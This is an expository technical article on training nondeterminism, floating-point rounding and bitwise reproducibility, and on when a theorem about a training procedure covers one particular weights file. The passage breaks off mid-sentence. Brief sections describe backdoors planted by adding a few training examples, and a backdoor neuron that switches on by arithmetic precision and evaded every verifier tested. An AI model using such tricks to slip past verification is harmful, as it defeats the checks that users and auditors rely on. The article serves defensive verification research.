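# Training nondeterminism and how a proof about a training procedure can cover one particular model

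## What a training run produces and what a proof about it must be attached to

Training nondeterminism is the tendency of a single training recipe to produce a different neural network each time someone runs it. A neural network is a long formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small language model has about a billion of them, and training sets them automatically from examples. The *recipe* is everything the trainer declares in advance: the architecture, the data, the code, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment) and the rule for drawing random numbers. A *run* is one execution of the recipe on particular machines, and it produces a file of weights that usually differs from one run to the next.

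For most purposes the difference between the two models doesn't matter, because they tend to perform about equally well on average. It matters when a mathematician has proved something about the training procedure, for instance that the error on new examples stays below some bound, and a user with one file of weights wants to know whether the proof covers that file. The proof is about whatever the procedure produces, so to apply it, the user has to know something about the run that produced the file, which the user probably did not observe.

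### The training loop

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, published an unusually complete recipe for a language model of 1.61 billion weights, which their company, Gensyn, built so that outsiders could check its training. Like nearly all such models, Open-1B came out of a loop with three operations. The program draws a *batch* of examples, in the main phase 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). It computes the *gradient*, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the model's error on that batch. Then it moves every weight a little the other way. In the simplest version, with $W_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\ell$ for the error on one example and $\eta$ for the step size, one pass through the loop is

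$$g_t = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla \ell(W_t; x), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Open-1B went through the loop 80,957 times and consumed 400 billion tokens.

Most trainers use an update rule that draws on information from earlier steps. Open-1B's rule, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute the next step. These averages make up the *optimizer state*. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a run: the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data. It is much larger than the file a user normally downloads. At the precisions Donaghy and colleagues chose, the averages for Open-1B fill about 13 gigabytes and the weights about 3. Someone who has only the weights cannot compute the run's next step, and so cannot check it.

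Since each step starts from the result of the one before, the whole run amounts to one large function:

W = F(recipe, data, seed, execution)

The *seed* is the number from which the program computes all its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the documents (for Open-1B it was 42). Data and seed are parts of the recipe, but they are listed as separate arguments because trainers often disclose one and withhold the other. "Execution" stands for the choices the recipe does not fix, such as the type of chip, the version of a software library, and the way the machines divide up a long sum. It is included mainly because computer arithmetic is inexact. If the arithmetic were exact, most of these choices would not affect W.

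### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores weights and gradients as *floating-point* numbers, the binary version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the resulting rounding with decimal numbers limited to three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer can only store 1250, so it loses the remaining 3.4.

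The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. That is enough to store 100,000,000 exactly, but at that size neighbouring numbers are 8 apart. So the position of the brackets decides the answer:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the lower line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999, but the format can't represent that number. The result is rounded to the nearest number it can represent, −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost. Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is therefore not *associative*, which means that moving the brackets can change the result.

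The difference is usually much smaller. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) adds three numbers close to 2, 1 and 8, and the two groupings give results about a millionth apart. Both are correct under IEEE 754, the standard that governs this arithmetic, and any compliant processor will return the same pair. The order of the operations and the rounding of each one determine the result, which is why exact repetition is possible. But the same numbers can be added in many orders. Thinking Machines added up a list of eight numbers 10,000 times in shuffled order and got 102 different answers, although the true sum is zero.

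Training consists largely of sums of this kind. It runs mostly on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a *reduction* is an operation that combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a neural network's work as mainly a sequence of matrix multiplications, with simple functions applied to each number in between. Each entry of a matrix product is a reduction. In a layer that takes in 2,048 numbers, each entry is a sum of 2,048 products. The gradient formula above contains another reduction, over the examples in the batch. A GPU computes a sum quickly by giving pieces of it to different threads and then combining the results. Changing the number of threads "rearranges parentheses in the long string of additions", as NVIDIA puts it.

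Such tiny errors don't reliably disappear over a long run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. So the formula needs "execution" as an argument, and a published recipe, even with its data and seed, does not determine one file.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible training

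GPU computations are mostly repeatable. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on one GPU a thousand times and got the same bits every time. Some kernels add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, but many use a fixed order for a given chip and input size. That order can change on another chip because different GPU designs may use different kernels for the same multiplication, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

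Training is *deterministic* if it gives identical bits each time it runs on the same machines, with the same software and the same parallelism layout (how the run's data, matrices and sums are divided among and within GPUs). It is *bitwise reproducible* if it also gives identical bits on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues insist on this distinction, and note that a run can give identical bits every time on one GPU but different bits on another model of GPU.

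In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models with the same version of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, the same seed and deterministic settings switched on, and still got different results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. PyTorch has a mode that avoids operations known to vary between runs, but according to its manual page *Reproducibility* (2026), complete reproducibility is not guaranteed across releases or platforms.

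Terms vary between sources, so a claim that a model is "reproducible" needs careful reading. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* uses "deterministic" and "run-to-run bitwise reproducible" for the same thing, so it applies the word "bitwise" to the weaker property. NVIDIA offers three levels for reductions in one of its GPU libraries: no guarantee, run-to-run, and GPU-to-GPU. Those labels are clearer because each one names what may change without changing the answer. If a run is merely deterministic, an outside checker needs the trainer's kind of machine, and perhaps the trainer's whole cluster, to repeat it exactly.

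### Fingerprints for files and runs

A *hash* identifies a particular file by a short fingerprint of fixed length, computed from a file of any size. Finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible. By the estimate in course slides from BYU, a brute-force search for such a pair takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash, or 2^128 for the common 256-bit kind. If two files of weights differ only in the last digit of one weight, their hashes will look unrelated, so comparing hashes cannot distinguish a harmless rounding difference from a different dataset. This is why so much work on verifying training goes into reproducing the weights bit for bit.

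A *commitment* is a published value that fixes data or weights without necessarily revealing them. A trainer who publishes one for the dataset before training starts cannot swap the dataset afterwards without detection. A bare hash can serve as a commitment, but if outsiders could guess the contents, they could hash their guesses to check them, so the trainer should mix in a secret random number first.

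A trainer can commit to thousands of checkpoints with a single hash by building a *Merkle tree*. The leaves are the hashes of the individual checkpoints, every node above them is the hash of its children, and the hash at the top, the root, is the commitment. To show that one checkpoint belongs to the tree, the trainer reveals only the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. With one leaf for each of Open-1B's 80,957 steps, that would be at most 17 hashes.

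A hash of the final weights identifies the file, but showing where the file came from requires a record of the training run. Donaghy and colleagues computed a hash of the batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step of Open-1B's training, so that an auditor who repeated a step in the middle of the run would have something to compare the result with.

### The two links

Stripped down, a theorem about training has this form: every run of procedure P that meets assumptions A produces weights with property Q. (Many theorems promise Q only with high probability, which complicates the wording but not the need for what follows.) A user who wants to conclude that one particular file has property Q must establish two things:

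- **The origin link:** the file is the output of an actual run of P.
- **The assumptions link:** that run met A.

Either link can fail while the other holds. The origin link could fail in a case that Srivastava and colleagues describe, where an education start-up wants a large language model adapted to its own teaching material but lacks the hardware, so it pays a training service to do the job. Suppose the agreed procedure satisfies every assumption of some theorem about what 10,000 steps of training achieve, but the service stops after 6,000 and bills for 10,000, or secretly adds its own data. The theorem is still true and still applies to the agreed procedure, but that procedure did not produce the file the start-up received.

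If someone else repeats the training and gets different weights, the mismatch doesn't show whether the service was honest, because training is nondeterministic and an honest service's weights would also differ from the repeat. A near match offers little reassurance either. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few added examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, and that checks which allow for small numerical differences could miss it.

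Duplicated web pages can break the assumptions link. Bounds on a model's error on new examples commonly assume that the training examples are independent draws from some source. Open-1B's data combines two large web collections, and Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates that appear in both. Two near-copies of a page are not independent draws, so a bound that counts them as two can be too optimistic. The origin of the file is not in doubt, since its makers designed the run so that others can repeat any step bit for bit. Repeating a step doesn't fix the bound, though, because it processes the same duplicates again.

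The training procedure can also differ from the one in the theorem. Open-1B's trainers scaled down unusually large gradients and skipped five updates whenever the gradient's overall size passed a threshold, which happened twice, for ten skipped steps in all. This was sensible, they disclosed it, and it probably made little difference to the model. But a proof about an algorithm that applies the plain gradient at every step would have to be extended to cover it. An earlier attempt at the run had a worse problem. A bug in the low-precision code for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, returned zeros for one whole group of gradients. The team noticed because the gradient's overall size was slowly rising, and they repaired the code. Checking an exact replay of the faulty run against its record would not have revealed the bug, because the replay would have produced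 the same zeros.

Rounding also causes trouble for the assumptions link. Theorems usually treat weights as real numbers, which can change by any amount. Open-1B stores its weights in a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, and it rounds each weight back to that format after every update. A weight of exactly 1 that should grow by 0.00045, the run's peak step size, therefore stays at 1. Getting identical bits on every machine would not help, because every machine would round away the same update. Whether this matters depends on the theorem, particularly on whether its proof allows for errors of that size.

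## Deciding whether the proof needs to be tied to a particular run

Showing where a file came from takes a lot of work, and some proofs don't require it because they apply to a file whatever its origin. Other proofs are useless without a record of the run, and sometimes even a perfect record of one run isn't enough. Which case applies depends on what the theorem guarantees about a single output. Below, $F(S, r)$ is the file of weights that the procedure produces from training data $S$ and random numbers $r$, with the rest of the recipe and the execution left implicit, and $Q$ is the property the user cares about.

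### What a theorem guarantees about one output

The most convenient theorems cover every output:

$$\forall S, r:\quad Q(F(S,r)).$$

They usually rest on the architecture and hardly at all on the training. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, built a network layer that predicts how small RNA molecules compete for a limited supply of a protein. The layer finds the free amount $f$ of the protein by solving $M = f + \sum_j x_j \sigma_j(f)$, where $M$ is the total supply, $x_j$ is the abundance of competitor $j$, and $\sigma_j(f)$ is the fraction of that competitor that holds a protein, which rises with $f$. Differentiating with respect to the abundance of competitor $k$ gives

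$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = -\,\frac{\sigma_k(f)}{1+\sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j'(f)} .$$

The numerator is never negative and the denominator is at least 1, so adding a competitor can't increase the free supply. Training changes the constants inside the curves $\sigma_j$ but can't change these signs. The result therefore holds after every training step, with any optimizer, error measure or dataset. A user only has to check that the file has this architecture and that its constants lie in the permitted range, and doesn't need to know which run produced it.

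Most guarantees about learning leave room for bad luck:

$$\Pr_{S,r}\big[\,Q(F(S,r))\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

The probability may be over the data, the seed or both. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical case, in which $Q$ is the property that the error on new examples differs from the training error by at most some $\epsilon$, and the probability is over the draw of the training set. Once the run is over, the file is no longer random and either has the property or lacks it, so $\delta$ is the failure rate of the procedure. A theorem of this form needs the origin link, because a user can apply the 95% (for $\delta = 0.05$) to the file only if it came out of that procedure, with data and seed drawn as the theorem requires, and nobody picked it because of how it turned out.

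A weaker form bounds only an average over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S,r}\big[L(F(S,r)) - L^*\big] \le \epsilon ,$$

where $L$ is the loss (the error on new examples) and $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any choice of weights achieves. Bounds on expected regret, the loss a learner accumulates over many decisions beyond that of the best fixed choice, look much the same. To get from the average to one run, the user can apply Markov's inequality: if $X$ is never negative, then $\Pr[X \ge a] \le \mathbb{E}[X]/a$. An expected excess loss of 0.01 therefore leaves at most a 10% chance that a given run has an excess of 0.1 or more. Nothing stronger follows from the average alone, because a procedure that misses by exactly 0.1 one time in ten and is otherwise perfect has the same average. For 95% confidence the user can claim only that the excess is below 0.2, which is twenty times the average.

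The condition that $X$ is never negative matters because the *generalization gap*, the error on new examples minus the training error, can be negative. Large negative gaps in some runs can offset large positive ones in others, so a small average gap doesn't limit the gap of any one run in this way. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use a single observed dataset to bound the expected gap. Their theorem holds "with probability at least $1-\delta$", where the probability concerns the dataset used to compute the bound. The bounded quantity is still an average over all the datasets that someone could have drawn, not the gap of the model trained on the observed one. They acknowledge this and sketch a looser bound for the gap of the actual run.

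Some theorems describe the distribution of outputs and have no meaning for a single file. The main example is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the result. In the definition that Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, use, a procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-private if for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and any set $E$ of possible outputs,

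$$\Pr_r[F(S,r) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr_r[F(S',r) \in E] + \delta .$$

A procedure with no privacy protection could produce an identical file, so inspecting the file can't replace knowing the procedure.

*Algorithmic stability* also compares outputs. It measures how much the loss on some example changes when the trainer swaps one training example for another. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker restate a bound from Hardt and colleagues for gradient descent on smooth convex losses. The change, averaged over which example the trainer swaps, is at most $\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_t \alpha_t$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$, and $L$ here limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. With $L=1$, 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.002. If a training service secretly ran ten times as many steps of the same size, the bound would be ten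 times larger, so the user needs to know the number of steps as well as the algorithm.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds cover a predictor that draws its weights at random. Training produces a probability distribution $\rho$ over weights, and the theorem compares it with a reference distribution $\pi$ that someone fixed before seeing the data. For an error between 0 and 1 and $m$ training examples, a common version is

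$$\Pr_S\left[\forall \rho:\ \mathbb{E}_{W\sim\rho} L(W) \le \mathbb{E}_{W\sim\rho}\hat L_S(W) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}\ \right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\hat L_S$ is the training error, and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, the average of $\ln(\rho(W)/\pi(W))$ under $\rho$, measures how far training moved the distribution. With 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and a KL of 100, the square root is 0.074. The guarantee covers the average error over $\rho$, and a single model drawn from $\rho$ can be much worse. Leblanc and Germain (2025) note in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that this makes the classical bounds unusable when someone must deploy a single fixed model.

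"Disintegrated" bounds repair this by including the draw in the probability. Rivasplata and colleagues proved a general one in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020). For the same error measure as above it becomes

$$\Pr_{S,\;W\sim\rho_S}\left[L(W) \le \hat L_S(W) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{\rho_S(W)}{\pi(W)}+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}\ \right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

A single-draw bound uses the log-ratio at the weights actually drawn instead of its average. Viallard and colleagues derived a variant that is easier to use as a training objective. They estimated that covering one sampled predictor adds about 0.002 to the bound for 5,000 examples, before the bound is converted into an error rate. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) contains further single-draw results.

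The file must still be drawn from $\rho_S$. If a trainer defines $\rho_S$ as the trained weights plus Gaussian noise, but publishes the weights without the noise because they work slightly better, neither formula covers the published file.

### Choosing among runs

Trainers often run a recipe several times with different seeds and publish the best result. If each of 20 independent runs has a 5% chance of violating a claim, the chance that at least one violates it is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Picking the run with the best measured score makes the problem worse, because it favours runs that scored well by luck.

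The usual correction is the *union bound*: the chance that any of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 0.05 over 20 runs, each run must meet the claim with $\delta = 0.0025$. The union bound doesn't require independence, which is useful here, since models that face the same test examples aren't independent. The price is often small. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a model exceeds its measured error on $n$ held-out examples by more than

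$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. For 10,000 examples this margin is about 0.012 at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.017 at $\delta=0.0025$. Even a million runs would widen it only to 0.029.

It is harder to learn how many runs there were. An auditor who repeats the published run bit for bit will confirm that it happened as described, but will learn nothing about the nineteen runs the trainer discarded. Announcing the seed in advance helps only if the trainer can't secretly announce twenty different seeds. Testing the chosen model on a second held-out set removes the need to count runs, provided that nobody uses that set until the choice is final. The margin then returns to 0.012, because only one model is tested on the new examples.

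How much a seed can matter depends on the property. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, identical except for the seed. For each of 100 test images they asked a verification program to prove that no small change to the image would change the network's answer. The share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 28.9 percentage points. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. (It was bound to be small, since they stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% on the test set.)

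Le and Cao conclude that picking the seed with the most proofs is unsound, because it amounts to tuning the model on the test. The winner's score is indeed suspect as a prediction about new images. On a second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, they split the test images in half and found that a network's score on one half sometimes predicted its score on the other poorly, with a correlation as low as 0.31. On the digits, the correlation never fell below 0.96. But each proof concerns one file and one image, so it remains true however many other files the trainer discarded.

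Restarts can even help. Suppose the expected excess loss on the given dataset, averaged only over seeds, is 0.01. Then the chance that three independent runs all have an excess of 0.1 or more is at most one in a thousand, and a held-out test can identify a run with a lower excess, up to the test's margin of error. This argument fails if the average is also over datasets, because an unlucky dataset can cause a large excess in all three runs.

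Selection costs nothing when the bound holds for all possible weights at once:

$$\Pr_S\left[\sup_{W}\,|L(W)-\hat L_S(W)| \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

A trainer can then try any number of seeds, or edit the weights by hand, and the bound still covers the result. The user needs to know about the training data but not about the run. But $\epsilon$ must allow for the worst weights anyone could write down. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights of 16 bits each, so there are about $2^{26\text{ billion}}$ possible files. Applying the union bound to all of them, and treating the model's roughly 98 million training passages as independent examples, gives a margin of about 9.6, which is vacuous because the error can't exceed 1. More refined measures of complexity give smaller margins than counting files, but Viallard and colleagues remark that this worst-case analysis makes a non-trivial bound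 hard to obtain.

PAC-Bayes bounds fall in between. They hold for every distribution over weights (the "$\forall\rho$"), so a trainer can choose the distribution after seeing the data, although a choice with a larger KL term gives a looser bound. They don't cover a trainer who draws twenty sets of weights from the chosen distribution and keeps the best.

### Fixed seeds and secret seeds

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but a theorem whose probability is over the seed also requires the seed to be drawn at random. Such a theorem guarantees that few seeds are bad, but it doesn't rule out that a particular seed is one of them, including 42, which Open-1B used and which is a popular choice among programmers. The guarantee applies if the trainer draws the seed at random and uses it once, and writing the seed down keeps the run repeatable. To convince others that the seed was random, the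 trainer could commit to the recipe and data first and then take the seed from a public lottery.

Other theorems have weaker assumptions. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker assume only that the random choices are fixed independently of the data, so a seed of 42 is acceptable if the trainer chose it before looking at the dataset. It is no longer acceptable if the trainer has also tried 41 and 43 on that dataset.

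Differential privacy creates a sharper conflict, because its randomness has to stay secret. Private training usually works by limiting each example's gradient and adding random noise at every step. Once the seed $r$ is public, the noise is public too, and the procedure has only one possible output for each dataset. Let $W = F(S,r)$ be that output and let $E$ contain $W$ alone. If the neighbouring dataset $S'$ leads to any other file, the definition requires

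$$1 \le e^{\epsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta ,$$

which holds only for $\delta = 1$, meaning no privacy at all. The corresponding attack is simple. Someone who knows every record but one, and suspects that the last belongs to one of two patients, trains on both versions with the published seed and compares the results with the published file. Bitwise reproducible training makes this attack easier, since the attacker can then look for an exact match on any hardware.

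An auditor who wants to replay a private run needs the noise used in that run. The trainer can show the noise to an auditor who is also trusted with the data, or use a zero-knowledge proof of training, which later sections cover. Publishing a bare hash of a 32-bit seed would reveal the seed, because someone could hash all of the roughly four billion possible values and look for a match.

### Bounding every set of weights the procedure could reach

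One way to avoid identifying the run is to prove the property for every file the procedure might have produced. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, does this for uncertainty about the data. It assumes that an attacker may have altered up to $n$ training examples, and computes lower and upper limits on each weight that hold whatever the attacker did.

At the start, both limits equal the initial weight. For each batch, the program pushes the ranges forward through the network to get a range for each output, and then backward to get a range for each example's gradient. It averages these, allowing for the $n$ most damaging alterations, and obtains a range from $g_L$ to $g_U$ for the batch gradient. The update then takes the worst case on each side, with $\alpha$ for the step size:

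$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\, g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\, g_L .$$

If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the gradients of those examples can be arbitrarily large, so the trainer has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The $n$ inserted examples can then change each entry of the summed gradient by at most $n\kappa$. The resulting limits apply only to training that clips this way.

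The limits are valid but can be very loose, as a model with a single weight $w$ shows. Let the loss be $(w-y)^2$, the starting weight 0, the step size 0.1 and the label $y$ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The gradient is $2(w-y)$. After one step the method gives a range from 0.18 to 0.22, which is exact. In the second step it computes one end of the gradient's range from the lowest $w$ and subtracts that gradient from the highest $w$, although $w$ can't be both at once. This gives a range from 0.316 to 0.404, while training can only reach values from 0.324 to 0.396. After 50 steps the computed range is about 1,800 wide, while the true range is 0.2 wide and has almost stopped growing.

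Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the ranges were on a classifier with ten weights and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. The widths of the ten ranges totaled 339.7 and took about two seconds to compute. An exact method, which encodes the whole training run as one optimization problem, gave 15.3 and took 54 minutes. They confirmed the exact limits by retraining with every possible flip. For bigger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that the ranges widen with network depth and training length until they may exclude nothing, though larger batches help. In their language-model experiments, they trained only a small classifier on top of the model.

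Sosnin and colleagues also assume that the initial weights, the order of the data and the hyperparameters stay the same. The limits therefore cover changes to the data but not a different seed. They note that these assumptions can be dropped, but that doing so takes more computation and loosens the limits further.

Once someone has proved a property for every point within the ranges, a user with one file can check whether each weight lies between its two limits. If all of them do, the file has the property, no matter who trained it or with what seed. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) describes a method that starts from the specification and searches for the largest connected region of weights in which every point meets it. The method then moves any later update of the model back into that region, so the updated model meets the specification regardless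 of the data and algorithm behind the update.

Bounds on reachable weights can establish some properties that examining a single file cannot. For example, they can show that a prediction would have been the same if any ten patients had withdrawn their records, or limit the model's average loss or a backdoor's success under any permitted tampering. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker obtain their stability values from such bounds. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses them to calculate how much noise a service must add to a model's answers to keep the training data private. Because the noise is added to the answers, the training seed could be public. However, the weights would have to stay secret, so this does not help anyone who wants to publish or download the file.

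### Proving the property of the finished file

The other way is to forget the training and prove $Q(W)$ for the file itself. Researchers have concentrated on *local robustness*, the property in Le and Cao's experiment. For a given input $x_0$, it requires that

$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x)=\mathrm{class}(x_0).$$

There are infinitely many such $x$, so testing can't check them all. CROWN, a method behind many current tools, covers them all at once by bounding each nonlinear step in the network between two straight lines. For example, a common activation function turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. If its input $z$ lies between $-1$ and 1, its output lies between $z$ and $(z+1)/2$. Chaining such lines through the layers gives a linear upper bound, $a\cdot x+d$, on a competitor's score minus the right class's score. Over the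 permitted inputs, this bound is largest when each coordinate is $x_0+\varepsilon$ where its coefficient is positive and $x_0-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. If that maximum is below 0 for every competitor, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the network may still be robust, since the straight lines overestimate the difference.

The user of such a tool supplies a network and a specification, but no information about training. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest that compares these tools using standard file formats and common hardware. The network's owner doesn't even have to reveal its weights. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, combined CROWN with zero-knowledge proofs, so that a hospital could publish a commitment to its weights and prove that the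 committed model is robust at a given input. Producing the proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds for a network with 2.9 million weights, but Open-1B is about 550 times larger.

Direct verification works for properties that one can write as a formula about the weights and a stated set of inputs. Privacy, stability and claims about which data went into the model can't be written this way.

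Low error on new examples depends on where the examples come from as well as on the weights, so it isn't a formula about the weights either. But a user can often measure it without any theorem about training. If the user collects 10,000 fresh examples after the trainer has published the file's hash, neither training nor selection can have used them, so the margin of 0.012 applies to this file however it was produced. This margin is tighter than most bounds derived from the training procedure. A training theorem is still useful when fresh labelled examples are scarce, or when the guarantee must be in place before anyone can collect them.

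### Theorems over real numbers and code that rounds

Like theorems about training, proofs about a finished file usually assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard warned in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can invalidate what a verifier has proved. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed how an attacker can exploit this. They added a neuron that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ to a network that reads digits. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and they used it to switch a backdoor on or off. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All eight verifiers they tested missed this backdoor. Another version depended on the order of addition. In PyTorch on a GPU, it misclassified nearly every image when it received them one at a time, but worked normally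 on batches of ten.

Rounding is unlikely to do this much damage by accident, but a user who verifies a file from an untrusted source can't assume that any damage would be accidental. In a close case, even ordinary rounding may change a prediction that was proved safe. The monotone RNA layer has a mild form of the same problem, since rounding could move its computed values in the wrong direction in the last digit, even though the exact values can't move that way.

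Interval methods can allow for rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász and colleagues proved that this covers the deployed network if the machine that runs it adds numbers in a fixed order and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the limits may miss results that the machine produces. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by converting the weights to integers, so their proof concerns the integer version of the model. A third approach is to verify the program code along with the weights. Manino and colleagues tried this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), using general software verifiers on networks written in plain C. Half of the verifiers returned a noticeable number of wrong verdicts, and the team judged that existing tools can't yet handle the scale of the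 problem.

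## Where two runs of the same recipe begin to differ

An auditor who repeats a run to check where a file came from needs to know why an honest repeat might produce different bits. Some causes act even when nobody has changed anything, while others appear only when the second run uses a different number of GPUs or a different kind of chip.

### Inside one GPU

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a sum as a tree in which each addition joins two numbers or earlier results. There are 15 such trees for four numbers and 135,135 for eight. On an NVIDIA GPU, each thread usually adds the numbers it holds, then groups of 32 threads combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads, or how many numbers each one holds, can change the tree. Other settings, such as how far ahead the program loads its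 data, affect only the speed.

If the program fixes the whole tree, a rerun on the same GPU gives the same bits. *Atomic additions* leave part of the tree unfixed. A large GPU contains around a hundred small processors that work independently, and an atomic addition lets each of them add its number to a shared total without overwriting another's addition. The processors add their numbers in the order they finish, which can change from one run to the next.

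The main case in language models is the backward pass of attention, which computes the gradients. Attention compares each token's *query* with the *keys* of other tokens and uses the results to weight those tokens' *values*, so training needs gradients for all three. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, divides the work. Each processor takes one block of keys and values and goes through the queries. It can sum the gradients for its own keys and values by itself, in a fixed order. But the gradient for a query is a sum over all the keys, so many processors each compute part of it, and by default they combine the parts with atomic additions.

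The forward pass of attention usually does each sum within one processor and so repeats exactly. Two reruns that differ only because of these atomic additions should therefore have bit-for-bit identical losses at the first step. The losses can differ from the second step on, once the optimizer has applied slightly different gradients.

Matrix products are less likely to differ between runs. A GPU normally assigns each block of the output to one processor, which adds the products in a fixed order. When the output is small and the sums are long, this would leave most processors idle, so a *split-K* kernel divides each sum among several processors. Reruns can differ if the processors combine their partial sums atomically. Combining them in a fixed order prevents this, but the result still depends on where the kernel split the sums. Qiang and colleagues note that training with large batches usually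 produces enough output blocks to keep a GPU busy without split-K.

The choice of kernel can also vary. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel based on the dimensions of the matrices, using unpublished rules. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), such rules always pick the same kernel for the same dimensions, number format and library version. An *autotuner* instead times a list of candidate kernels on the machine and keeps the fastest. When two candidates are almost equally fast, a brief disturbance can change which one it keeps. The run may then repeat perfectly until someone restarts the program and the autotuner picks a different kernel, which adds numbers in a different order. Yang and colleagues point out that a driver update can have a similar effect, because the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code only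 when the program loads.

Reruns may also differ because of a bug. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on a thousand GPUs at ByteDance. One kernel contained a *race*, meaning that threads used the same memory without an enforced order, and for rare patterns of tokens this corrupted a few rows of a gradient. The faulty run matched a correct one until step 3,081, when its loss was off by 0.00001. Experienced developers spent five days switching settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause.

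An atomic addition counts every contribution once, so it changes only the rounding, but a race can make a gradient wrong by any amount. A theorem that allows for small errors in each gradient might cover a run with atomic additions but not one with a race. Zhou and colleagues therefore hold the harmless sources of variation constant, such as random numbers, data order and the choice of kernel, and treat any remaining mismatch as a likely fault. Their tool has also detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption, in which the hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

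### Between chips

Programs usually build different trees on different GPU models because they divide the work to suit the number and size of each chip's processors. Even the same tree can give different results on chips that round differently.

Most of the arithmetic in training takes place in *tensor cores*, units that multiply small blocks of matrices and add up the products (AMD calls its version matrix cores). A tensor core lines up several products by their binary points, cuts off the digits that don't fit, and adds what remains in a single step, whereas the IEEE 754 standard would require rounding after every addition. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that on NVIDIA's V100 generation, the order of the terms within one such step doesn't affect the result. The result does depend on how many terms the chip adds at once and how many digits it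 keeps.

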